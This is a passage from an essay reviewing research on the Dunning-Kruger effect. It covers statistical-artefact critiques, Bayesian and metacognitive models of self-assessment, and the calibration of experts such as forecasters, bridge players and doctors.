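In the worked example, the bottom quartile appears to judge itself less accurately than the top only because the average student says 62. Burson, Larrick and Klayman argued in 2006 that this average depends on how easy the task seems, since people tend to rank themselves high after an easy task and low after a hard one, as they did on Moore and Healy's quizzes. If the average student said 38, the bottom quartile would be only 18 points too high and the top quartile 42 points too low. Burson and colleagues found roughly this pattern in three studies using trivia and word games made to seem easy or hard.

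Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the 1999 tests were difficult, with students getting between 49% and 66% right on average. This does not quite answer the argument, which was about how difficult a task seems, and the card puzzles evidently seemed manageable to the people who failed them. But Burson and colleagues then need to explain why a test doesn't seem hard to someone who fails it almost completely, which is what the dual-burden account was meant to explain.

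The team's better reply used data from outside the laboratory. At a college debating tournament, 58 debaters guessed after each preliminary round whether they had won, before learning the results. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter thought they had won 95% but had won 77%. Almost everyone was overconfident. Overall, the debaters thought they had won 75% of the time but had won 47%, and the bottom quarter's error of 37 points is not much larger than that overall gap. The debaters' estimates also followed their results far more closely than the Cornell students' percentile guesses did. The flatness of the line relating estimates to results therefore varies a good deal between settings, which is hard to see from the 1999 graphs alone.

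The ends of the scale can also bend the line. A student at the 12th percentile can underrate herself by at most 12 points but can overrate herself by nearly 90. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) modeled this limit in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. They used the grades of 665 students at an economics college in Moscow, who predicted their mark out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three marks. In the model, every student's prediction is the true grade plus a random error that is too high as often as too low, except that nobody can predict less than 0 or more than 100, so the model moves any prediction outside that range back into it. Because real students don't predict exactly 0 or 100, Magnus and Peresetsky then let the end points vary from person to person.

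Statistical effects alone can produce a pattern in which low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky report that their statistical model fits the data almost perfectly, and conclude that the effect exists but "does not reflect human nature".

That conclusion is too strong for their data. When they estimated the size of the random errors in the usual way, they got a standard deviation of about 12.7 marks, close to the students' actual spread of about 13. With errors of that size, the ends of the scale matter only to students very close to them. In the simplest version of the model, students who earn 10 marks would predict about 11.5 on average, and those who earn 30 would predict about 30. The resulting curve fit the data reasonably well for low grades but not for high ones, where there were few students. The near-perfect fit came from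 a second method, which set the standard deviation at 29.6, more than twice the students' actual spread. The ends of the scale do explain part of the pattern, especially for percentiles, where a quarter of the class is within 25 points of zero. Krajč and Ortmann suggested something similar in 2008, adding that students at selective universities may bunch toward the low end of their own group. But Dunning and his colleagues calculated that this bunching, even if it occurred, would account for only a small part of the pattern.

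### The dispute over self-rated intelligence

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed a way round these difficulties. Regression and the better-than-average effect both produce a straight line in a plot of people's self-ratings against their measured ability. The line is too flat and too high, and the ratings are scattered around it by about the same amount at every level of ability. If less able people really judge themselves less accurately, the data should depart from this pattern, and Gignac and Zajenkowski tested for that in two ways.

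One method, the Glejser test, measures how far each person's self-rating lies from the line relating self-ratings to ability, and checks whether the distances are larger among people of low ability. The other checks whether the line bends. If skill brings self-knowledge, self-ratings should hardly rise with ability at the low end, where people can't tell how good they are, and should rise more steeply at the high end. Gignac and Zajenkowski gave an intelligence test to 929 people who had also rated their own intelligence on a 25-box scale. When sorted into quartiles, the results showed the Dunning-Kruger pattern. But the Glejser correlation was −0.05, practically zero, and the line did not bend.

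In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, the philosopher Avram Hiller (2023) objected to how the two researchers had converted boxes into IQ points. They counted the first box as an IQ of 40, the second as 45 and so on up to 160. Somebody who marks box 20 of 25 probably means that she is brighter than about 80% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded her as claiming 135, which only one person in a hundred exceeds. Somebody who marks box 10 probably thinks he is a little below the middle, at an IQ of about 96, and they recorded him as claiming 85. If his real IQ is 84.5, he has overestimated himself by 11.5 points, but the recorded error is half a point. Hiller argued that the conversion hid the mistakes of less intelligent people and exaggerated those of more intelligent people. The brightest people in this study appeared to overestimate themselves,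 though in most studies they underestimate themselves, and Hiller took this as a sign that something was wrong with the conversion.

Hiller accepted that the two tests made sense and acknowledged that he was guessing what people meant by the boxes they chose. He suggested rerunning the analysis with his own conversion. The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), reports doing so and still finding no evidence for the effect. It also reviews the only study identified that had asked people to rate their intelligence in percentiles, as Hiller recommended, and reports that the data from that study largely failed to support the effect too.

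Curtis Dunkel and colleagues had meanwhile set out to replicate the 2020 study with two ordinary rating questions, such as how intelligent people thought they were compared with others of their age, and had converted the answers to look like IQ scores. Hiller thought this had much the same problem. Dunkel wrote to him that the easiest and most valid method would be to leave the data untransformed. This is possible because neither test requires self-ratings and results to be on the same scale.

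Hofer and colleagues had already avoided most of Hiller's objection. They showed 281 people, most of them university students, a graph of how IQ is distributed in the population and asked them to place themselves on it with a slider. The quartile method produced the Dunning-Kruger pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. The newer tests gave some support for it in verbal intelligence only. I would not make much of this exception, because people judged their verbal ability least accurately and the study measured it least reliably. A sample of well-educated young adults also contains few people of low ability, the group in which the effect would appear.

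Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, found a similar result outside intelligence. They asked 425 people, and then another 317, to think of creative uses for things like a brick or a car tyre, and had judges rate the ideas. Participants placed themselves slightly below the middle compared with others, so there was no better-than-average effect to inflate the errors at the bottom. The quartile method still showed the pattern every time, but the newer tests did not support it consistently. Lebuda and colleagues also note that the Glejser test measures how far off people's guesses are, but not whether they are too high or too low.

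In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) measured how much overestimation remains after accounting for a straight-line relationship between people's test scores and their self-estimates. In two samples of about 3,500 people each, who took tests of grammar and logical reasoning, the most he found was 7 to 9 percentile points. This occurred only among roughly the lowest 0.2% of participants, who all scored no better than chance. Scores that low are a poor measure of ability, because the person may have been guessing or not trying.

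The results count against the idea that poor performers are worse than other people at noticing their mistakes. They count less against a milder version of Kruger and Dunning's explanation. If everybody notices half of their mistakes and never doubts a right answer, a student who gets 9 questions out of 20 right will think she got 14.5, and one who gets 17 will think he got 18.5. A whole class's guesses would form a straight line when plotted against actual scores, so a researcher looking for a bend would find none. Yet the weaker student overestimates her score by more because she fails to notice mistakes and has more of them to miss. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to examine how well people recognise individual mistakes.

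### Does an artefact make the misjudgement unreal?

Some critics who call the pattern an artefact also say that weak performers judge themselves quite well. Gaze, for example, cites a 25-question test of scientific literacy that he analysed with Nuhfer's team. After each question, students said whether they had "nailed it", were not sure or had no idea. In the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated their scores and 3.9% significantly underestimated them, so Gaze counts nearly 80% as fairly good judges. Dunning had criticised Nuhfer's 2017 analysis for using crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. If the same cut-off applies here, a student could be wrong by nearly five of the 25 questions and still count as a good judge. Even on this generous measure, overestimators outnumbered underestimators by about four to one.

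In other studies the errors are plainly large. Dunning cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower in an obstetrics and gynaecology exam had expected a B− on average. In another, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and only three of the 36 realised it. After watching a video of themselves, 17 did. The resuscitation result is alarming for patients, but it doesn't really avoid regression artefacts, although Dunning offers it as evidence that does. Students who failed can only be wrong by thinking they passed, and if nearly everybody assumes they passed, most of the errors will be among those who failed.

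How much low scorers really misjudge themselves depends on which statistical artefact produces the pattern. A student who did badly through bad luck is better than her mark, so her high opinion of her ability was partly correct, and that part of the error disappears when she sits another exam. If people in general know little about where they stand, the low scorers' errors are entirely real. They are no worse at judging themselves than their classmates, but a middling guess is further from the truth for them.

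In their reply to Dunning in The Psychologist, McIntosh and Della Sala accept that some overconfidence has psychological causes, as when someone applies a wrong rule for compound interest and believes it is right. They also expect suitable methods to show that the poorest performers are often the least able to tell their successes from their failures. But they add that a person can be bad at this without being overconfident, since someone who can't tell which of their answers are wrong may still know that many are.

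## Are poor performers worse at noticing their own errors?

Kruger and Dunning argue in their dual-burden account that weak students overrate their total scores because they are worse than strong students at telling which of their answers are wrong. Guesses about a total are a poor test of this. A student who correctly guesses that she got 12 out of 20 may know exactly which answers were right, or she may have picked a number near the middle and been lucky. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models of how people make such guesses, and some have also asked people how sure they are after each answer.

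### Falling back on what one expected

A rival explanation builds on Moore and Healy's proposal that their quiz-takers started with an expectation and revised it only as far as the evidence warranted. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which the starting expectation is called a prior.

Poor performers can misjudge their scores by more than strong performers even when both sense how they did equally well. Suppose everyone taking a ten-question quiz expects to score 6, because earlier quizzes went well, and knows that scores usually fall within about two questions of what people expect. The average score turns out to be 5. Afterwards, each person has a feeling about their score that is right on average but typically off by two questions, up or down. The expectation and the feeling are equally reliable, so the best guess is halfway between them. On average, someone who scored 2 will guess 4, someone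 who scored 5 will guess 5.5, and someone who scored 8 will guess 7. The weakest performer's guess is two questions too high, and the strongest performer's is one question too low.

If people's sense of how they did on the quiz were typically off by only one question, it would deserve four times as much weight as what they expected beforehand, and the person who scored 2 would guess 2.8. So the errors are large because people learn little about their performance while taking the quiz, and lopsided because people start out optimistic.

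Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, explain the idea with the example of someone who has never played darts. Before her first throw, her best guess is that she is about average for a beginner. Three misses should lower that guess a little, and a hundred should lower it a lot. Until they have enough evidence, poor players will overestimate their skill and good players will underestimate theirs. These are real misjudgements rather than artefacts of bad luck on a test, but they are not irrational.

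Real people may not be that sensible. Greenberg and Cobeta asked 1,817 Americans how many out of 100 people of their own age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. Greenberg and Cobeta reproduced the trend by pulling everyone's guess toward the average and then adding six IQ points, but this shows little, since they could adjust both the size of the pull and the number of points to fit. The darts story also fits intelligence rather badly, because adults have had decades of school marks and arguments to learn from. Greenberg and Cobeta accept that staying near the average despite plenty of evidence would be irrational.

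### Modelling the missed mistakes

The two explanations predict slightly different graphs. The dual-burden account implies that the strong student's feeling about her score in the ten-question quiz is more reliable than the weak student's. If hers is typically out by one question and his by two, she will guess 7.6 instead of 7, while he still guesses 4, so the line of guesses bends. Gignac and Zajenkowski had tested for this bend using self-rated intelligence.

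Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, went looking for this bend. In their model a person first judges each of her answers, and may judge it wrongly:

chance of thinking an answer right = (1 − ε) × chance that it is right + ε × chance that it is wrong

The error parameter ε is the chance that a person misjudges whether one of her answers is right. If ε is 0.2, someone with three right answers out of ten will think, on average, that 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8 of them are right, and someone with nine will think that 7.4 are. If ε is 0.5, her judgements are no better than chance, and everyone will think, on average, that they got five. The person then combines these judgements with her prior beliefs about her ability and the difficulty of the questions, and allows for lucky guesses, to estimate her ability. The model converts this estimate into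 a score.

Jansen and colleagues compared two versions. In the Bayesian version ε is the same for everyone. In the dual-burden version it falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of answers right)

The versions differ mostly at the extremes, where an ordinary sample has few people, and the usual graph with one point per quartile hides the difference. So Jansen and colleagues recruited about 4,000 people online for each of two studies, one using Kruger and Dunning's 20 grammar questions and the other their 20 logic questions, both reconstructed as closely as possible. They excluded people who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, so that inattentive participants would not be counted among the lowest scorers.

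| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score (of 20) | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average guess | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best ε if it is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best ε if it depends on the score | 0.45 (none right) to 0.35 (all right) | 0.50 (none right) to 0.35 (all right) |
| Typical error in predicting a guess, Bayesian version | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| Typical error in predicting a guess, dual-burden version | 3.74 | 3.94 |

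The dual-burden version fit better in both grammar and logic, and with samples this large the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain was tiny, with total squared error falling by 1.0% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, or two to three hundredths of a question for a typical person. These percentages slightly understate the gain, because most of the error is scatter between individuals that neither version could have predicted. The Bayesian version accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's guesses in grammar and 4% in logic, compared with about 9% and 5.5% for the dual-burden version. By either measure, the Bayesian version reproduces most of the pattern without assuming that weak students are worse at spotting mistakes.

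It is also unclear whether ε measures what its name suggests. Taken literally, the fitted values mean that a student with a perfect score misjudges 35% of her answers, which is hard to believe. In the model, a person who judges every answer correctly still overestimates a low score, because she reports an estimate of her ability instead of counting her correct answers. Jansen and colleagues did not ask participants about individual answers. They found that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs produces similar graphs, and they say their conclusions concern how much people learn from their own performance in general.

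### Would rational people show the pattern?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that we should expect the Dunning-Kruger pattern from rational people. His *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020) begins with an urn that holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws a coin and will toss it 100 times. A sensible bystander is 60% confident of heads on every toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never. The bystander is therefore certain to be badly calibrated, despite having made no mistake. In the same way, people's confidence can differ from their share of right answers even when it is no higher than the evidence justifies.

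Dorst then simulated an ideal reasoner, Bianca, who can read the exact bias of every coin and sets her confidence to match. She is perfectly calibrated across all tests. But on the tests where she got only 60% right, her average confidence was 72.7%, and on those where she got 90% right, it was 77%. She looks overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones. Difficulty depends on the person taking the test, so those who do badly are the ones who found it hard, and they will overestimate themselves the most. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) also argues that difficulty is relative to skill and that the Dunning-Kruger pattern follows from the hard-easy effect. In its experiment, people judged their own performance on a task, and the least able were again the most overconfident.

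Like Merkle's perfect judge, Bianca misjudges her results only through luck, which is the double-dipping problem again. The effect is also too mild, since only about 0.06% of her tests went as badly as 60%, whereas the students at the bottom of the 1999 card study got almost everything wrong. Dorst recognized this and added a second assumption, that in some subjects the evidence people have is misleading. With this change, 17.5% of the simulated tests fall below 60%, and the hard-easy effect looks much more like the real one.

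When people's evidence is misleading, Dorst disagrees with Kruger and Dunning less than he first appears to. A student who has learned a wrong rule of grammar, applies it carefully and feels sure of the result has reasoned well from bad evidence, and she also fits the dual burden. Dorst warns against calling her irrational and says researchers must work out how a rational person would score before they diagnose a bias. He made the case in detail for questions with two possible answers. The published version, *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), adds only the suggestion that his argument also applies to tests like Kruger and Dunning's, in which people rank themselves.

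### Asking after every answer

A more direct approach is to have people judge each attempt as they make it. In *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019), people pointed at a dot or, after a delay, at where it had been, and said after every try whether they had hit it. An earlier block of trials measured skill, so no score was used twice. Less skilled people were worse at telling hits from misses, but this contributed little to the overestimation.

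In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person until everyone hit the target equally often. The less skilled were still worse at judging their own attempts, but the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. If poor insight alone caused overestimation, the less skilled should still have overrated their success. The result doesn't rule out the weaker possibility that everyone overlooks the same fraction of their misses, because people who miss equally often would then overestimate themselves equally.

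The same laboratory also studied a task much closer to grammar and logic than pointing at dots. It used measures that separate three things people can learn from a confidence rating, and the differences between them matter for the whole dispute.

Suppose people solve puzzles with two possible answers, one on the left and one on the right. Psychologists sum up how well someone tells the two cases apart with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"):

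*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often she picks left when left is correct, the false-alarm rate is how often she picks left when it isn't, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who answers correctly 84% of the time on both sides has a *d′* of about 2, someone who does so 69% of the time has about 1, and someone who is guessing has 0.

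Suppose a solver also rates her confidence after each answer. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well those ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Researchers express it as *meta-d′*, the *d′* that a perfect judge of her own answers would need to produce the same ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is *meta-d′* divided by *d′*. A strong solver with a *d′* of 2 and a *meta-d′* of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5, meaning she uses only half of what she knows when rating her answers. A weak solver who scores 1 on both measures has an efficiency of 1, so she knows less but uses all of it. Metacognitive bias is the general tendency to give high or low ratings. Researchers calculate it by averaging confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers with equal weight, so that people don't look more confident merely because they were right more often.

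According to *How to measure metacognition*, metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their errors, rises with performance more or less automatically. Someone who can't tell which answer is correct can hardly know whether they have chosen it. Weak performers are therefore almost certain to have lower sensitivity, even if they are no worse at judging their own thinking. If they are worse at it, their metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity adjusted for performance, should be lower too.

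McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested 151 people, nearly all students or graduates of Edinburgh University, on visual puzzles. They fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing and two options to fill the gap, and the grid disappeared after 17 seconds. Participants attempted 48 puzzles that measured their skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence after each of these from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their score and their rank among 100 Edinburgh students.

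The familiar pattern appeared, with skill correlating at −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score. People placed their rank at 58 on average, so the errors in rank were larger among low performers. They estimated their score at 62 when the true average was 78 (on a scale where 0 means guessing), and the errors in score were larger among high performers. Which end had the larger errors thus depended on whether the group as a whole overestimated or underestimated itself, as the Bayesian account implies.

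On the three measures, the weak performers came out as follows:

- Their sensitivity was lower. It had a correlation of 0.66 with *d′*, and on average the ratings used about all the information that the answers did.
- Their efficiency was no worse. The correlation was −0.13, and chance could easily produce one that small.
- They were less confident than strong performers, with a correlation of 0.30 between *d′* and bias.

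People at all levels rated wrong answers similarly, below 2.5, but strong performers rated right answers much higher than weak performers did.

The weakest part of McIntosh and colleagues' case is their conclusion that the poor performers were as unconfident as they should have been. The poorest solved barely more than half of the puzzles, and guessing would solve half, yet their average confidence rating was 2.3, near the middle of the scale. A supporter of Kruger and Dunning could call that overconfident. McIntosh and colleagues answer that people may use the lowest rating to mean "I'm sure this is wrong", and that the best performers also averaged about 2.3 when they got a puzzle wrong. Both points are reasonable, but ratings in words can't settle the matter because, unlike stated probabilities, they can't be compared directly with the share of right answers.

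The remaining step was a path analysis of what produced the overestimation. This method splits the link between two things into the routes by which one might affect the other. The link between skill and errors in estimated rank was −0.54, which split into −0.69 through performance on the 90 puzzles and +0.15 through the metacognitive measures. The plus sign means that differences in metacognition slightly weakened the negative link. For errors in estimated scores, the best-fitting model gave −0.45 through performance and +0.15 through metacognition. In the full model for scores, the metacognitive route was −0.12, which has the sign Kruger and Dunning would expect, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

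The route through performance was bound to be strong, because the researchers calculate the error by subtracting performance from the estimate. The other number is more informative. In the dual-burden version of Jansen's model, weak performers rely on an optimistic prior because they have less information about their answers, so low sensitivity should go with overestimation. The researchers found no detectable link between the two in these puzzles.

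McIntosh and colleagues also report that a model with performance alone beat the others by a very large margin, but this result can be set aside. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which is only comparable between models of the same data, and the simpler model had fewer variables to account for. Its score was 1,433 points better where it had one variable fewer and 2,885 points better where it had two fewer, which is about the difference that leaving out variables makes by itself.

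### Evidence for and against from other tests

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, pooled 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied words or pictures, predicted which they would remember, and then tried to recall them. Better learners were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember, with a correlation of −0.10, because they recalled many items they had expected to forget. The analysis excluded multiple-choice tests because a poor learner who rightly expects to forget an item may still guess it correctly, and her accurate doubt then counts as a misjudgement. Weak students guess more, so such tests make them look worse at monitoring than they are. Predicting what one will remember may differ from recognising a mistake one has already made, but the study does not suggest that skill automatically brings self-knowledge.

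The best recent evidence for Kruger and Dunning's account comes from a university exam in the United Arab Emirates. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, had 653 students estimate their mark out of 100 and then rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were of the estimate. The bottom quarter scored 47 and guessed 71. They were less sure of their guesses than the top quarter (3.2 against 3.9 on average), which suggests they had some sense that their guesses were off. But within the bottom quarter, the students whose guesses were furthest off were the most sure of them, whereas in the top quarter the students furthest off were the least sure. Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for the dual-burden account.

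Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation for the reversal. In every quarter, students who gave themselves a higher mark were surer of it. The weak students who were furthest off had mostly guessed highest, so they would be sure, while strong students who were far off had usually guessed too low and would be unsure. The relationship was weak in any case, explaining about 6% of the variation in sureness among the bottom quarter.

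### Dunning against McIntosh and Della Sala

In March 2022, some months before the Edinburgh puzzle study appeared, Dunning debated two of its researchers in The Psychologist. He argued that the pattern survives when researchers avoid double-dipping, as Feld and colleagues had done. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) agreed that it survives but not that this supports his case. They wrote that regression occurs even without measurement error, as it does between height and weight, which researchers can measure precisely. The loose relationship between people's self-ratings and their ability doesn't show why it is loose, or that poor performers are especially unaware of their errors.

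Dunning's strongest evidence was the result from Jansen and colleagues, whose better-fitting model included his 1999 assumption that poor performers are worse at noticing their own errors. McIntosh and Della Sala replied that the assumption improved the fit only slightly, at the far ends of the range, and that the quartile graphs looked the same with or without it. Their argument about the size of the improvement is more convincing, but Dunning is right that the model with his assumption fit better in both samples.

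He also cited studies in which the people who knew least about a subject, such as vaccines or false news stories, were overconfident about it. McIntosh and Della Sala objected that some of these studies measure the same thing twice. For example, if a test of knowledge about autism includes myths about it, people who believe those myths are bound to score badly.

In a 2006 study by Vnuk and colleagues, nearly all the resuscitation students failed without realizing it. Fourteen of them recognized their failure after watching themselves on video, so they presumably knew what proper resuscitation looks like but could not observe themselves while doing it. The other nineteen watched their videos and still did not see that their technique was inadequate, as the dual-burden account describes. To show that they were worse than others at spotting errors, though, researchers would have to give the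 same videos to students who had passed.

Part of the dispute was over what "the effect" means. Dunning accused his critics of confusing the idea behind the effect with one way of measuring it, and then wrote that the effect is real whatever produces it. McIntosh and Della Sala pointed out that he used "the effect" to mean an explanation in the first remark and a pattern in data in the second. They had never denied the pattern. Dunning complains in Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* that critics concentrate on the first two of the four studies in the 1999 paper. The fourth study included the ten-minute lesson.

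### People who follow a wrong rule

Both sides accept that people with a systematic misconception can be genuinely overconfident. In his reply, Dunning describes a 2013 study he published with Williams and Kruger, in which people answered financial questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One question asked what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. Some people added £5 a year and got £200, and they were quite confident because their method had given them an answer. People with no theory of how interest works were more aware that they did not know. Dunning argues that a statistical artefact would not depend on what people believe about interest, yet overconfidence was greatest among those with a systematic misconception.

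The card puzzles in the 1999 study all depended on one rule, so poor performers may have been applying a wrong rule there too. That would explain why a short lesson corrected so much, and why grid puzzles and pointing tasks, for which people have no existing theory, show no comparable effect.

Some questions bring a wrong answer to mind even in people who hold no mistaken theory about the subject. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave seven such questions to 169 women at a university in Abu Dhabi. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. "First" springs to mind, but the answer is second. Among low scorers, these intuitive errors predicted misjudged scores better than other errors did. Among high scorers, neither kind of error predicted them. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that answers that come quickly feel right, so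 people count them as correct when estimating their score. The seven questions had low internal consistency, so who counted as a high or low scorer was partly luck. In an earlier study by Pennycook and colleagues, which used eight such questions, people who got two or fewer right averaged 1.4 correct answers but thought they had 4.8.

In the puzzle study, McIntosh and colleagues set wrong-rule cases aside as special. Such cases may be rare in a laboratory that uses unfamiliar shapes, but they could be common in topics such as money, where people already have firm ideas. Neither side in the exchange estimated how common they are.

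## Does overconfidence fade as people become expert?

To find out whether a weak student will judge her own ability more accurately once her grammar improves, researchers have to follow people as they learn, or at least compare people at different stages in the same subject.

### The beginner's bubble

In four of the six studies in Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned tasks that were completely new to them, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from informative but inconclusive symptoms. After each diagnosis, they found out whether they had been right, according to an essay Dunning co-wrote, excerpted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

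Sanchez and Dunning found that participants began cautiously, but after only a few patients their confidence quickly outpaced their accuracy. The researchers call this the beginner's bubble and traced it to theories that participants had built on a handful of cases. Feedback could encourage such theories by chance. Suppose half the patients are sick, and half have red eyes, which are unrelated to the disease. There is still a one-in-eight chance that red eyes will correctly indicate whether each of the first three patients is sick. With six useless symptoms, the chance that at least one fits the first three patients perfectly is 55%.

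Later patients contradicted these theories. Confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, then began to rise again. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy. People's ratings of their own knowledge surged among young adults, then were flat at older ages until late adulthood, when they rose again. Actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. But comparing age groups isn't the same as following people through life, because people now in their seventies grew up with different banks, pensions and schools.

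The diagnosis studies are the best evidence for the popular "Mount Stupid" curve, but they support only its initial rise. Confidence climbed too fast after a little learning, then paused rather than falling into a "Valley of Despair." The studies also ended long before anyone could have become an expert.

### People who know a little science

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence*, Lackner, Francisco and colleagues (2023) analysed four large surveys of the general public that spanned 30 years in Europe and the United States. Respondents could answer "don't know" to questions about scientific facts, so the researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, people with intermediate knowledge were the most overconfident, and they also had the least positive attitudes towards science.

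*A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that the European data came from 84,469 interviews in 34 countries, with up to 13 true-or-false questions each. People who got very few questions right mostly admitted that they didn't know the rest. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* presents this as contrary to the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the two conflict less than that suggests. Kruger and Dunning's account requires a minimum of knowledge, which their 1999 students all had but people who get almost no science questions right may lack.

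A bigger problem is that the true-or-false format would produce a peak in the middle anyway. Of two people who know no science, one might answer "don't know" to all 13 questions and score zero. The other might guess every time, get six or seven right by luck and the rest wrong, and so be recorded as an overconfident person of intermediate knowledge. Someone with 12 right answers can get only one wrong. Wrong answers would therefore be most common in the middle even if willingness to guess had nothing to do with knowledge.

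To check their result, the researchers ran a new survey and used two direct measures of confidence, which also showed confidence growing faster than knowledge, according to their institute's press release, LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023). That is a more modest finding than a peak at intermediate knowledge, and I find it more believable. According to the release, the "don't know" measure may not work outside science, and the study can't establish causation.

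### Weather forecasters, bridge players and doctors

Some experts are very well calibrated. American weather forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and in 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren studied bridge players. In bridge, pairs of players bid on how many rounds they can win, and the highest bidders must then try to win that many. Before the cards were played, Keren asked players how likely the highest bidders were to succeed. The experts' probabilities matched the results closely, while the amateurs were overconfident.

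In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance only weakly to moderately, and that physicians often err toward overconfidence. Self-assessment was especially poor for clinical performance, as opposed to factual knowledge.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions quickly, offered an explanation that fits these cases. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. How sure the expert feels is a poor guide, because people feel sure when the evidence fits a coherent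 story, even if the story is wrong.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Nobody can be sure whether it will rain tomorrow, but some patterns of pressure and cloud make rain more likely, and forecasters know by the next evening whether it rained. In bridge, the laws of probability govern the deal, and players find out within minutes whether their contract succeeded, losing points if it failed.

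Medicine meets the first condition fairly well, since diseases have typical symptoms, but it often fails the second. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, because the patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

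Sanchez suggested to APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that the doctors least prone to the beginner's bubble are those fresh out of medical school, who ask when they don't know, and those with long experience, who do know. This is true of experienced doctors only if experience has corrected their mistakes, which is doubtful when feedback is missing.

Some researchers cited by Fraundorf and colleagues doubt that overall calibration matters most in a clinic. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr argue that a doctor seldom needs to know how good she is in general, but does need to recognise the particular patient for whom she should slow down, a skill closer to discrimination than to calibration. People have some of this ability. When Eva and Regehr let learners skip test questions, the learners tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong.

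The Kahneman and Klein conditions don't guarantee good calibration either. In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated part of Keren's study with 190 players at amateur tournaments in Warsaw, who made 2,318 forecasts. Contracts that players thought impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, and those they thought certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. The amateurs played the same regular game as the experts and saw their results just as quickly. They may have lacked enough practice, or they may have been people who would never have become experts, and comparing the two groups can't show which.

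Confidence in their own skill doesn't seem to explain the players' overconfidence. The declarer, who plays the hand, gave much the same forecasts as the opponents trying to stop him. In two of the four tournaments, Krawczyk and Wilamowski drew three players at random and paid them up to 200 złoty according to their Brier scores, but forecasts in those tournaments were no better. Because so few players were paid, though, the average player had little to gain by thinking harder.

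### Knowing more without being tested on it

Experts are never tested on much of what they know about their field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry. The students served as experts on the university, and the professionals served as experts on the industry. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

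On the questions that asked for a percentage, experts' ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time and novices' 41%, when both should have done so about 90% of the time. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups.

The experts knew more, so the middles of their ranges were closer to the truth. But their ranges were also narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices' did. Suppose 20% of the students at a university are postgraduates. A novice guesses between 30% and 60%, and an expert guesses between 22% and 30%. Both ranges miss, so both people are overconfident, but the expert's range would be much more useful for planning postgraduate housing.

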